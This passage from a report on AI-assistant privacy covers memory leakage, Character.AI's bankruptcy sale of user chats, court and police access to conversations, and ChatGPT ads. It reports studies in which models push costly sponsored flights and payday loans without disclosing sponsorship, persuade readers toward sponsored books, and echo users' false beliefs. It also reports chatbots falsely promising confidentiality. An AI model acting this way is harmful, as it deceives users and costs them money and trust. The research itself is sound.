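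These models are more than a year old, and the test was harder than everyday use in one respect, because it gave the model every stored fact at once, while many memory systems select those that look relevant. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because it supplied the labels used to judge it. Selecting relevant memories would not fully solve the problem, because the models often chose the right subject but shared too much about it. For example, GPT-5 usually gave the financial aid office the financial facts it needed, but added others it didn't need.

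Together, these findings show how a remark to an assistant could later harm the user. Suppose a user asks an assistant in March for meals that won't aggravate her colitis. The assistant gives her a good meal plan and saves a note about her illness without asking. In June she deletes the chat, but the note remains because the assistant stores it separately. In September she asks the assistant, which can now send email, to move a job interview to the following week. The assistant searches its memories for anything relevant and finds the note about her illness, which could explain a change of date. It then writes an email saying that she needs to move the interview because of her colitis. If she has given it general permission to send email, the message goes to the employer before she has read it.

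If the employer doesn't care, she has lost only some control over who knows about her health. But if the employer quietly prefers another candidate, she has lost a job and will probably never find out why. If the assistant had no memory of her illness, it could only have asked for a new date. If it had the memory but needed her to send the email, she could have read the draft and deleted the sentence. Researchers or the companies have documented every step up to the email, but there appears to be no public case of the whole sequence happening to a real user.

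The same note would also save her from explaining her illness again the next time she wants a recipe. A good remedy would keep that benefit, or at least let her decide whether it is worth the risk.

### What an assistant should not remember

Telling the model to be careful helps only partly. When Mireshghallah and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to include only what was strictly necessary, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before it wrote was more promising. The reasoning version of Qwen-3 30B leaked less than the non-reasoning version and included almost as many of the necessary facts.

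Training can also help. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, Schneier (2026) describes a study that trained models on about 700 invented examples of what to share in which situation. The models made far fewer improper disclosures and still completed their tasks. But training for other goals can undo this progress. *Privacy Collapse* (2026), which used the CIMemories benchmark, reports that a model trained to be more helpful may volunteer private details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

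*Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, by Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, proposes sorting the same memories into compartments by subject, so that a request about work need not bring up notes about health. The colitis note would then be available for recipes but not for an email to an employer. This keeps the benefit of memory, but anyone who got into the account could still read the note.

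Xu and colleagues chose to keep some information out of memory altogether. They surveyed 146 people who had wanted an AI assistant to forget something they had told it, and derived 15 categories of information from the 179 incidents they collected. These include the usual legal categories, such as health, finances and political beliefs, as well as low opinions of oneself, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and moments of loneliness or shame. A person might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job.

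Many of these people had to share details to get advice on a relationship, a legal problem or their mental health. Others had written while upset, drunk or half asleep. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, but the user has to choose one before typing. According to AI Toolbox, a temporary chat can still draw on existing memories unless the user selects an "unpersonalized" one.

Xu and colleagues' program, Fence, protects all 15 categories by default, and users can switch off protection for those they don't mind the assistant remembering. When a message falls into a protected category, Fence keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after 24 hours unless the user objects. The assistant can still use the information to answer. In the example above, the user would still have received her meal plan, but there would have been no note to find in September.

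The 15 participants who had struggled with the standard controls also tried Fence. They rated it as easier to use and more trustworthy, and their understanding of what the program would remember improved most clearly. Mental effort did not fall significantly. Each participant spent about an hour with both versions and worked with a fictional scenario, so the study provides little evidence about whether people would still like Fence after a month of having conversations disappear. It also measured trust in what the screen displayed, and a company could display the same message even if its program's memory worked quite differently.

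Some participants found the protection too broad. One pointed out that a single sensitive remark would keep an entire conversation out of memory, even one that held months of useful context. The same participant noted that a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's trauma.

Fence also has to recognise the categories correctly. In a test on 1,300 messages, the small model that it runs on the user's own computer found 82 percent of the sensitive content, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94 percent, with a similar share of wrong labels. Missing a sensitive conversation is worse for the user than protecting a harmless one, because the sensitive fact enters memory and can end up in any later message. After a harmless conversation is protected by mistake, the user may have to repeat a preference.

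Forgetting more can even make an assistant more useful. *Personalize-then-Store* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 users who each needed long-term memory for different things. One user might plan a honeymoon over several months and only occasionally ask for a recipe, while another might do the reverse. When the system skipped passing conversations, it had more room for the important ones and retained them better. This worked well only when the researchers told the system which conversations to skip. The automatic methods they tried brought only small gains.

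Dash and colleagues offer a remedy that doesn't depend on the assistant's maker: a program that rewrites a question before the user sends it. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. More than 94 percent of the rewritten questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. Rewriting suits general questions, but someone who wants advice on their own drug interactions has to say which drugs they take.

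Jarin and colleagues suggest that when an assistant does save information to memory, it show a short notice giving the type of information, the purpose and how long it will be kept. They would also require consent or a PIN for the most sensitive categories. If ChatGPT showed a notice for every memory it now creates, users would soon tire of them, as they do of the permission requests they approve by reflex. If it saved ordinary preferences silently and asked only about categories like those in Fence, the requests would be rare enough that a user might still read them.

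## Character.AI's user chats: records that pass to buyers, courts and police

When an assistant's maker fails, its users' conversations can pass to a company they have never heard of. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including chatbots that pose as therapists and doctors. Unlike Muse, it doesn't work in its users' accounts, but many users have told it things they would be unlikely to put in an email. Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and is seeking to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The service had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing cited in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

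### What the company put up for sale

The assets include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), each chat is linked to the user's profile and IP address, and to a risk score if the company flagged the user. Some chats are sexual, and others are about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Removing the names would not protect these users much. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that detailed chats over several months can easily identify a person.

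The chatbots had promised confidentiality. One told a user that it was a "safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without permission. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that another, which posed as a therapist in a test by two consumer groups, said everything would stay "just between you and me". Muse gave Joe Thomas a similar false assurance about what Meta could see. A language model can produce such a promise because it suits the character, regardless of what the company's contracts allow. A user has to read the privacy policy to find out who may receive a chat, and even the policy may not give a definite answer.

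### What a privacy policy can and cannot prevent

When a company goes bankrupt, its property goes towards paying its creditors, and customer data can be the most valuable thing it owns. The toy retailer Toysmart failed in 2000 and tried to sell its customers' data, including children's birthdays, although its privacy policy promised that it would "never" do so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued to stop the sale, then settled and let Toysmart sell the data under certain conditions. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes how the case led Congress to amend the Bankruptcy Code in 2005.

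The amended law protects personal data if, on the day a company files for bankruptcy, its policy forbids transferring the data to unaffiliated buyers. The company may then sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. The court may approve the sale only after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, holding a hearing and considering the circumstances, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would break another law.

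So a company that promised never to sell user data may still be able to sell it, but a court will have to review the sale. Kyle Miller, a privacy lawyer, wrote in *The Increasing Need for Consumer Privacy Ombudsmen* (2025) that virtually every online privacy notice now allows the company to transfer data in a sale or bankruptcy. A court may then conclude that the sale fits the policy and that no ombudsman is needed. The Bankruptcy Code also defines personal data narrowly. Miller lists names, home and email addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card numbers, which leaves out a description of someone's eating disorder.

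Character.AI told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed the company to transfer their data if the business was sold. The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

The July update probably didn't create the permission, although its timing looks bad. In May, according to a copy recorded by the website ConductAtlas, the policy already allowed the company to disclose "certain information" in a sale of its assets. The Trustee's office asked the company to document earlier versions and how it had told users about changes. This matters because the law applies the policy in force on the filing date, whereas many users will have joined under an older one.

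If a company breaks its privacy policy, the FTC or a state attorney general can sue it for deception, using the policy as evidence. The policy is less useful as protection, because it cannot stop a thief or override a court order, and users have no say in how the company rewrites it.

### The states' objections

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to protect users in any sale. They set nine conditions for a buyer. The template contract that the company filed on 5 November contained none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The court could still add conditions when it approves a sale.

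The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered an appointment, and on 18 November the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert.

An ombudsman can only advise. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* reports that ombudsmen spend a median of about 30 hours on a case and that many of their reports reuse text from earlier ones. Thomson had less than three weeks before the sale hearing. Strict recommendations also meet resistance because they lower the sale price. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, the ombudsman suggested that Barnes & Noble receive some customer data only if the customers opted in. Barnes & Noble objected that this and other suggestions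 "would destroy the value of the transaction" because customers wouldn't reply.

By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the Character.AI sale. They objected that the proposed terms would let the buyer ignore the company's privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data, and resell the data. Saubestre had told Smalley that the old policy would bind a buyer unless users consented to a change. Users cannot safely rely on that while the attorneys general read the contract differently, but a clear condition in the court's order would remove the doubt.

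The states also objected to the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. The company was one day old when Character.AI chose it, and its contract named no parent company or investors. The judge approved it to open the auction on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

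### The December auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay a further $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

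The company denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says adults' information will move with the platform so they can keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts of users under 18, and the data associated with them, will not go to Smirks and Pangs.

The company's argument is reasonable for adults. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may well want the history to survive a sale, and a buyer that runs the same service has an ordinary reason to hold it. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient changes but the purpose may stay the same. That could change if the service later loses money and the owner looks for other ways to use the data, for which there is a market. According to Smalley, Google has offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for its employees' personal data, to train AI models.

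Leaving out minors' data meets one of the states' main demands, but it works only if the company knows which users are minors. If a 15-year-old gave a false birth year and the company never noticed, that user's chats will go to the buyer with the adults' chats.

The exclusion may not cover what the models have already learned, either. Character.AI trains its models on users' interactions, and Jones points out that deleting a chat doesn't remove it from a model trained on it. Such a model can sometimes reproduce personal information from its training data. The FTC has previously ordered companies to destroy models as well as data, as it did in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from children under 13. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models. A pause would protect users better, but the assets would lose value while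 creditors wait.

Without the minors' accounts, about 19 million US accounts remain. Even if the entire winning bid were for these accounts, and none of it for the app, the brand or the models, it would come to about $1.70 per account. Many users would presumably pay more than that to keep their chats out of the sale, but the auction gave them no way to do so.

By 5 December the court had not approved the sale, so no chats had passed to Smirks and Pangs under the deal. A hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close the sale at the end of the month. Users distressed by the prospect have already suffered what Calo calls subjective harm, but for everyone else the sale has so far created only a risk of harm. Adults who don't want their chats transferred can try to delete them before the sale closes, although the audit of assistants' memories found that deletion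 can fail.

### Data that stays after a user disconnects

Users can also lose control of a record without a change of owner, because disconnecting an account does not delete data the agent has already taken from it. Reports in August 2026 raised this problem with Instinct, a startup's personal agent.

Keeping the copy puts users at risk, but does not harm them until a thief, a new owner or a court obtains it, or the agent uses it in a message. A company can have decent reasons to keep some of the data, such as letting users check what the agent did in their name. That justifies keeping a record of actions for a stated period, but hardly a copy of the whole inbox. The simplest remedy would be to ask users, when they disconnect a service, whether they also want to delete everything the agent took from it.

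### Courts: preserved chats and the Heppner ruling

A court can order a company to keep chats that its users have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have erased. OpenAI normally erases deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. While the order was in force, OpenAI had to keep these chats for most consumer accounts, although the account holders were not involved in the lawsuit.

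OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. The publishers also asked for a sample of chats, and in January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order that OpenAI give them 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Everyone who deleted a chat in those months lost the ability to have it erased on time, though for most of them this was a very small loss. The greater risk is that someone could recognise a user from a conversation, as Saubestre warned about Character.AI's chats. But the publishers' lawyers were looking for copied articles, and court rules restrict what they may do with the material, so the risk is much smaller than when chats are sold without conditions.

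Bradley Heppner, a finance executive charged with fraud, used Anthropic's assistant Claude to work out a possible defence once he knew he was under investigation. He later gave the results to his lawyers. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that neither of the two usual legal protections covered the documents.

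Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer. He also held that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect users' chats and disclose them to others, including government authorities. The work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not protect the documents either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to use Claude. Giving them the documents afterwards did not change this.

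A clause in a privacy policy can harm a user in two ways. It permits the company to pass on the user's data, and a court can then cite it as a reason the user should never have expected privacy.

If Heppner had put the same questions to his lawyers, the answers would have been privileged. Rakoff also suggested that the result might have been different if his lawyers had told him to use Claude. The agents found the documents in his home, so deleting every chat from Anthropic's servers would not have protected him.

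Other courts may decide differently. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also in February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. He treated ChatGPT as a tool, not as a person to whom she had disclosed her thinking. The two rulings can be reconciled because she was acting as her own lawyer. Neither binds other courts, so for now people with a legal problem run the risk that the other side will read what they type.

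### Police: what OpenAI changed after Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Employees had discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, its threshold for doing so. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

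Later that month OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. It could now refer a user even if the conversations did not reveal a target, a means and a time for the planned violence. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

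The people who died were not the assistant's users in the sense used here, so their deaths are not direct harm. The deaths should still be weighed, because a report to the police might have prevented them, though nobody can know whether it would have. The police would have received the information about eight months before the attack and might have found no grounds to act.

Mistaken reports can harm users. Someone who is writing a thriller, or who says they are furious with a colleague, could be visited by police. They might lose their job or, at worst, be hurt in the encounter. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI wrongly reported one in a million of its 1.2 billion weekly users each week. That would be 1,200 people a week. A lower threshold for reporting catches more people who are planning violence, but also more of the vastly larger number who aren't.

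A correct report also leaves the user worse off, at least if it leads to an arrest. That counts as direct harm by the definition used here, but few people would consider it a reason not to report. Some users might even be better off if someone stopped them.

### Whether conversations with an AI should be privileged

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued since 2025 that conversations with an AI should be protected like conversations with a lawyer, doctor or therapist. He pointed out that people use ChatGPT as a therapist, and that a court could force OpenAI to hand over those conversations.

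The best legal support for this is *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts. The Court reasoned that therapy depends on patients speaking frankly, which they won't do if they expect a court to hear what they say. It added that a privilege keeps little evidence from courts, because without one many patients would never have said these things. The same may be true of someone who asks an assistant about an addiction. There is also an argument from fairness, because someone who can afford only a chatbot creates evidence by asking questions that a defendant with money can put to a lawyer in private.

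The second half of that reasoning fits AI less well. Character.AI's records show that people tell chatbots a great deal without any privilege, so a privilege might remove evidence that would have existed anyway. Lawyers and therapists are also trained and licensed, and can lose their licence if they breach their duties to clients. An AI company has no comparable relationship with its users. Because people use assistants for almost everything, a privilege for all conversations would cover a fraudster's bookkeeping as well as a patient's fears.

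Chats can also help users in court. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and her case rested on what a chatbot had said to him. If a company could invoke the privilege, it could hide its own product's failures. The privilege would have to belong to the user, or to the family after the user's death, so that they could waive it.

The two sides disagree less about warnings of violence than they seem to. Existing privileges do not protect a client who seeks a lawyer's help with a future crime. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient threatens. An AI privilege with the same exceptions would still have allowed OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account. The two sides still disagree about who should judge the danger. A therapist knows the patient, while an AI company relies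 on software that scans millions of strangers' messages and on employees who may see only a few.

A narrow privilege seems easier to defend than a general one. It could cover conversations in which a user seeks legal, medical or psychological help, with the usual exceptions for threats and planned crimes. Courts would have to decide where such a conversation begins and ends, which is hard when a user asks about a divorce and a recipe in the same chat.

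But a privilege only limits what courts can demand or admit as evidence. It would have helped Heppner, but it would not by itself protect Character.AI's users, whose chats are going to a buyer without a subpoena. They would need either a duty of confidentiality that binds the company and anyone who later buys it, or a service that never keeps a readable copy of their chats.

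## Advertising in ChatGPT: personal data used to influence the user

A company can profit from its users' conversations without selling them, by charging advertisers to reach the people who had them. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Within six weeks, the advertisements were reportedly bringing in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year, as Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask for a Table*.

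### Who sees the ads, and which data selects them

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* (October 2026), ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a low-priced subscription. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users on the more expensive plans or to users it believes are under 18. It estimates age partly from the topics people discuss and the times they use ChatGPT, so it will misjudge some users.

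Ads in ChatGPT are labeled and appear below the answer. OpenAI says that a separate system selects them, that advertisers can't change the answer, and that ChatGPT can't access an ad unless the user shares it.

The ad system uses the current conversation and the user's general location and language. It also uses the device type, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. If personalisation is on, it can also use earlier chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to previous ads. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

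When several ads qualify, OpenAI weighs their relevance against other factors, including each advertiser's bid, so a high bid can show the user a less relevant ad. At the launch, TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported only that the most relevant advertiser would come first. The newer description, which includes bids, may just be a fuller account of the same system.

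Ads do not appear next to conversations about health, mental health or politics, but the help page does not specify whether an illness saved in ChatGPT's memory can influence an ad next to a chat about holidays. This could affect many people, since Dash and colleagues found health details in the ChatGPT memories of about a third of their participants.

### What advertisers learn, and what users can switch off

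OpenAI gives advertisers totals, such as the number of views and clicks. It says it never gives them users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or IP addresses. If a user writes to an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees those messages.

A click on an ad can also tell the advertiser something about the user's conversation. If a law firm's ad appears in conversations about divorce, the firm can guess why someone who clicked on it has come to its website, even without seeing the chat.

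Users have several ways to limit the ads:

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off ad personalisation | Other chats, memories and ad history no longer affect the ads | Ads based on the current chat |
| Turns off only "past chats and memory" | Ads rely more on the current chat | Ads based on reactions to earlier ads |
| Deletes ads data | OpenAI stops using that data to select ads | A copy for up to 30 days, and the chats themselves |
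| Opens a temporary chat | No ads in that chat | Ads in other chats |
| Chooses the free version without ads | No ads | Fewer messages, and no access to some tools |
| Pays for Plus or Pro | No ads | The cost of the subscription |

The first option suits people who don't mind ads but don't want them chosen based on their past conversations. It is free, and ChatGPT can still use its memory when answering.

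### The attorneys general's inquiry

In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into OpenAI (The Next Web, 2026). On 12 June New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company for documents on advertising, how it keeps users engaged, consumer and health data, and the treatment of minors and older people. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns "seriously", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

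A subpoena lets the states demand internal OpenAI records that users can't see. These records could settle whether health information in a user's memory ever affects the ads they get. The subpoena itself doesn't show that OpenAI did anything wrong.

### When sellers pay the adviser

Someone who asks an assistant which mattress to buy wants the best one for their money. If a mattress company pays the assistant's maker, the maker has a reason to favor that company's mattress, even if another is better. People know that shops and financial advisers who work on commission have this conflict of interest, and can treat their advice with caution. They may be less wary of an assistant that recently helped them through a family crisis.

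OpenAI argues in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that people often use ChatGPT to compare options, and that ads can then help them find products they will love. This is sometimes true. Someone who has complained to ChatGPT about shoes that pinch may be glad to see an ad for a wide pair. Ad income also helps pay for a service that many people use for free.

Whether the ad benefits this user depends on what they would have bought without it. If the advertised shoes fit better or cost less, the user gains from the use of their personal data. The user loses only if the ad leads them to buy a worse or more expensive pair.

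OpenAI's separation of ads from answers gives users some protection, because they can compare the ad with advice that no advertiser has influenced. This protection would disappear if an assistant's maker told the model to favour sponsors. Several experiments in 2026 tested this scenario.

### Models that favour a sponsor's flight

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in the role of a booking assistant. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Its instructions encouraged but did not require it to favour the sponsor.

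Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 percent. Newer models have since replaced these and could produce different results.

In a second test, the user had already chosen a flight from an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models still often brought up the sponsored alternative. On average, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 percent of those replies and left out the price in 21 percent. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, so a user could check every fact in such a reply and still not learn that the airline had paid for the mention.

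The most worrying test involved users in serious financial trouble. The instructions told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted them in at most 1 percent of replies. Every other model shown in the results did so in at least 60 percent, although the instructions gave them an easy reason to refuse.

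Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. The downloadable models recommended the expensive flight in 47 percent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53 percent. These percentages are approximate because another model classified the replies. When a different model classified the same replies, the figure for the downloadable models rose to 71 percent.

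The researchers also found an easy defence for users. When the request asked for a neutral comparison table and then for the cheapest acceptable flight, the sponsored flight's share fell to 1 percent for the downloadable models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The paper's title attributes this to the table, but telling the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, without a table, reduced the rates to 2.4 and 6.5 percent respectively. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from telling the model how to choose. Asking for the cheapest option works for flights, where price often matters most, but is less useful to someone choosing a therapist.

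None of these experiments shows that ChatGPT favours its advertisers. The researchers wrote the instructions, and OpenAI says that it keeps advertisers out of the answers.

### The user's wealth as a reason to charge more

Maier and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the two OpenAI models, the user's wealth and the commission the booking site would earn. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased that share from 10–15 percent to about 90 percent.

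Wu and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference when the models had to infer the user's circumstances from details in the request. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to well-off users 64 percent of the time and to poorer users 49 percent.

The rich traveller gets nothing extra for the $700, although one can defend this behaviour on the grounds that the money matters less to them than to a poor traveller. An assistant with a memory could also use much more information than the few details in one request. A user who mentioned a pay rise in March would hardly expect the assistant to recommend a more expensive flight in September because of it.

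### How often people follow a persuasive assistant

A model's recommendation can harm the user only if they follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

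The last column below combines two things: whether participants noticed any bias, and whether they could identify the books the system had promoted.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
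| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first in a chat raised the rate only slightly over the search page, and that increase could be due to chance. The rate more than doubled when the model was told to persuade people. The labels and warning barely reduced it, and that reduction could also be due to chance.

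ChatGPT labels its ads, but the experiment suggests that labels protect users much less than keeping ads separate from answers does. Users therefore depend on OpenAI to maintain that separation, which is hard to verify from outside the company. Researchers could ask the same product questions from accounts with and without ads and compare the answers. They would need to use the app or website, because that is where consumers get their recommendations, as *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out.

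It is less clear whether the participants were worse off. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had convinced people and not merely pressured them into choosing.

That may be true, but a successful sales pitch also makes people value a bad purchase, so the dollar test can't distinguish a book that suits the reader from one they were only talked into wanting. Asking participants a month later whether they had read the book and liked it would have been more informative. They also didn't pay for their books, so the study couldn't measure overspending.

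The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. In the three groups with a persuasive model, the share of people who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. On the search page, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

### Whether personal details make a model more persuasive

If personal data makes persuasion much more effective, an assistant's memory is valuable to advertisers and risky for its user. Two well-known studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether personal data has this effect.

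In the first, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters received personal details about their opponent, such as age and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human without them 64.4 percent of the time. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also gives the result as an 81.2 percent increase in the odds of persuasion. The two figures are equivalent, because 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1.

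In the second, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion on nearly 77,000 people. Personalising the model's arguments shifted opinions by less than one extra point on a 100-point scale. The amount of factual information in the replies mattered more, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

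Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. The 64.4 percent result comes from comparing a model that had personal details with a human who had none, so part of the advantage may come from the model itself. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal information, which isolates its effect. Their sample was also more than 80 times as large, and small studies are more likely to overestimate an effect. For the kind of information they tested, mainly demographic details and initial opinions, their result is more reliable.

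Later research remains mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more for charity than generic ones in one of two studies. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An ad based on a mistaken memory of the user might therefore be less effective than a generic ad.

In the book experiment, participants chose sponsored books more often when the model tailored its pitch to each person, and even more often when it attached warnings to the other books, a tactic that requires no personal data. The models chose their own tactics, so the experiment can't show that either tactic caused the increase.

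None of these studies tested a model that had years of its user's conversations. Those conversations may reveal much more about the user than age and party do, such as that they fear failure or can't refuse a bargain. A long memory might also make an assistant more persuasive by increasing users' trust in it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to see an AI as a friend if it could draw on their previous chats. But greater trust doesn't always change what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

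### Influence without an advertiser

An assistant can also mislead its user when nobody has paid to influence its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values.

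One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 percent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level can be the difference between a moderate case and a severe one.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe problems of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent of those about software development.

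Most of these conversations only created a risk. The researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018 percent. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't tell the chatbot.

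Claude usually agreed too readily with false beliefs that users already held, for example that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, rather than inventing new ones. In a separate sample, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. A company that trained its assistant mainly on such ratings could make the problem worse even with no advertiser involved.

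The study can't show whether stored data contributed, because the researchers analysed each conversation separately. The only hint comes from a group of users who were strongly attached to Claude. Some kept "memory files" with names, anniversaries and a shared history so that the relationship could continue from one chat to the next. But Sharma and colleagues suggest that memory might also help, because a model that retained a user's values could be less likely to distort them. An assistant could, for instance, remind someone who wants to send an angry message that they regretted the last one.

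Most of the harm in this study seems to have come from bad advice alone, and the users sent the regretted messages themselves, so it is probably not direct harm. It may still be severe, but if it came only from advice, restricting the assistant's memory or access would not have prevented it.

### When influence becomes direct harm

The harm from a bad purchase is the easiest to measure. In the flight experiment by Maier and colleagues, the sponsored flight cost $1,350 on average and the other $600. A user who would otherwise have taken the cheaper flight loses about $750 by following the advice. This is direct harm if the assistant recommended the expensive flight because it remembered that the user was rich, or if it booked the flight for them. If it gave everyone the same bad advice and left the booking to them, the loss is just as large but isn't direct harm.

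*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating a model's choice of product as a measure of what a person gains or loses. Calculating that requires knowing what the user would have done otherwise, which the model's recommendation doesn't show. Some users would have ignored the recommendation, and others would have paid more for a better departure time.

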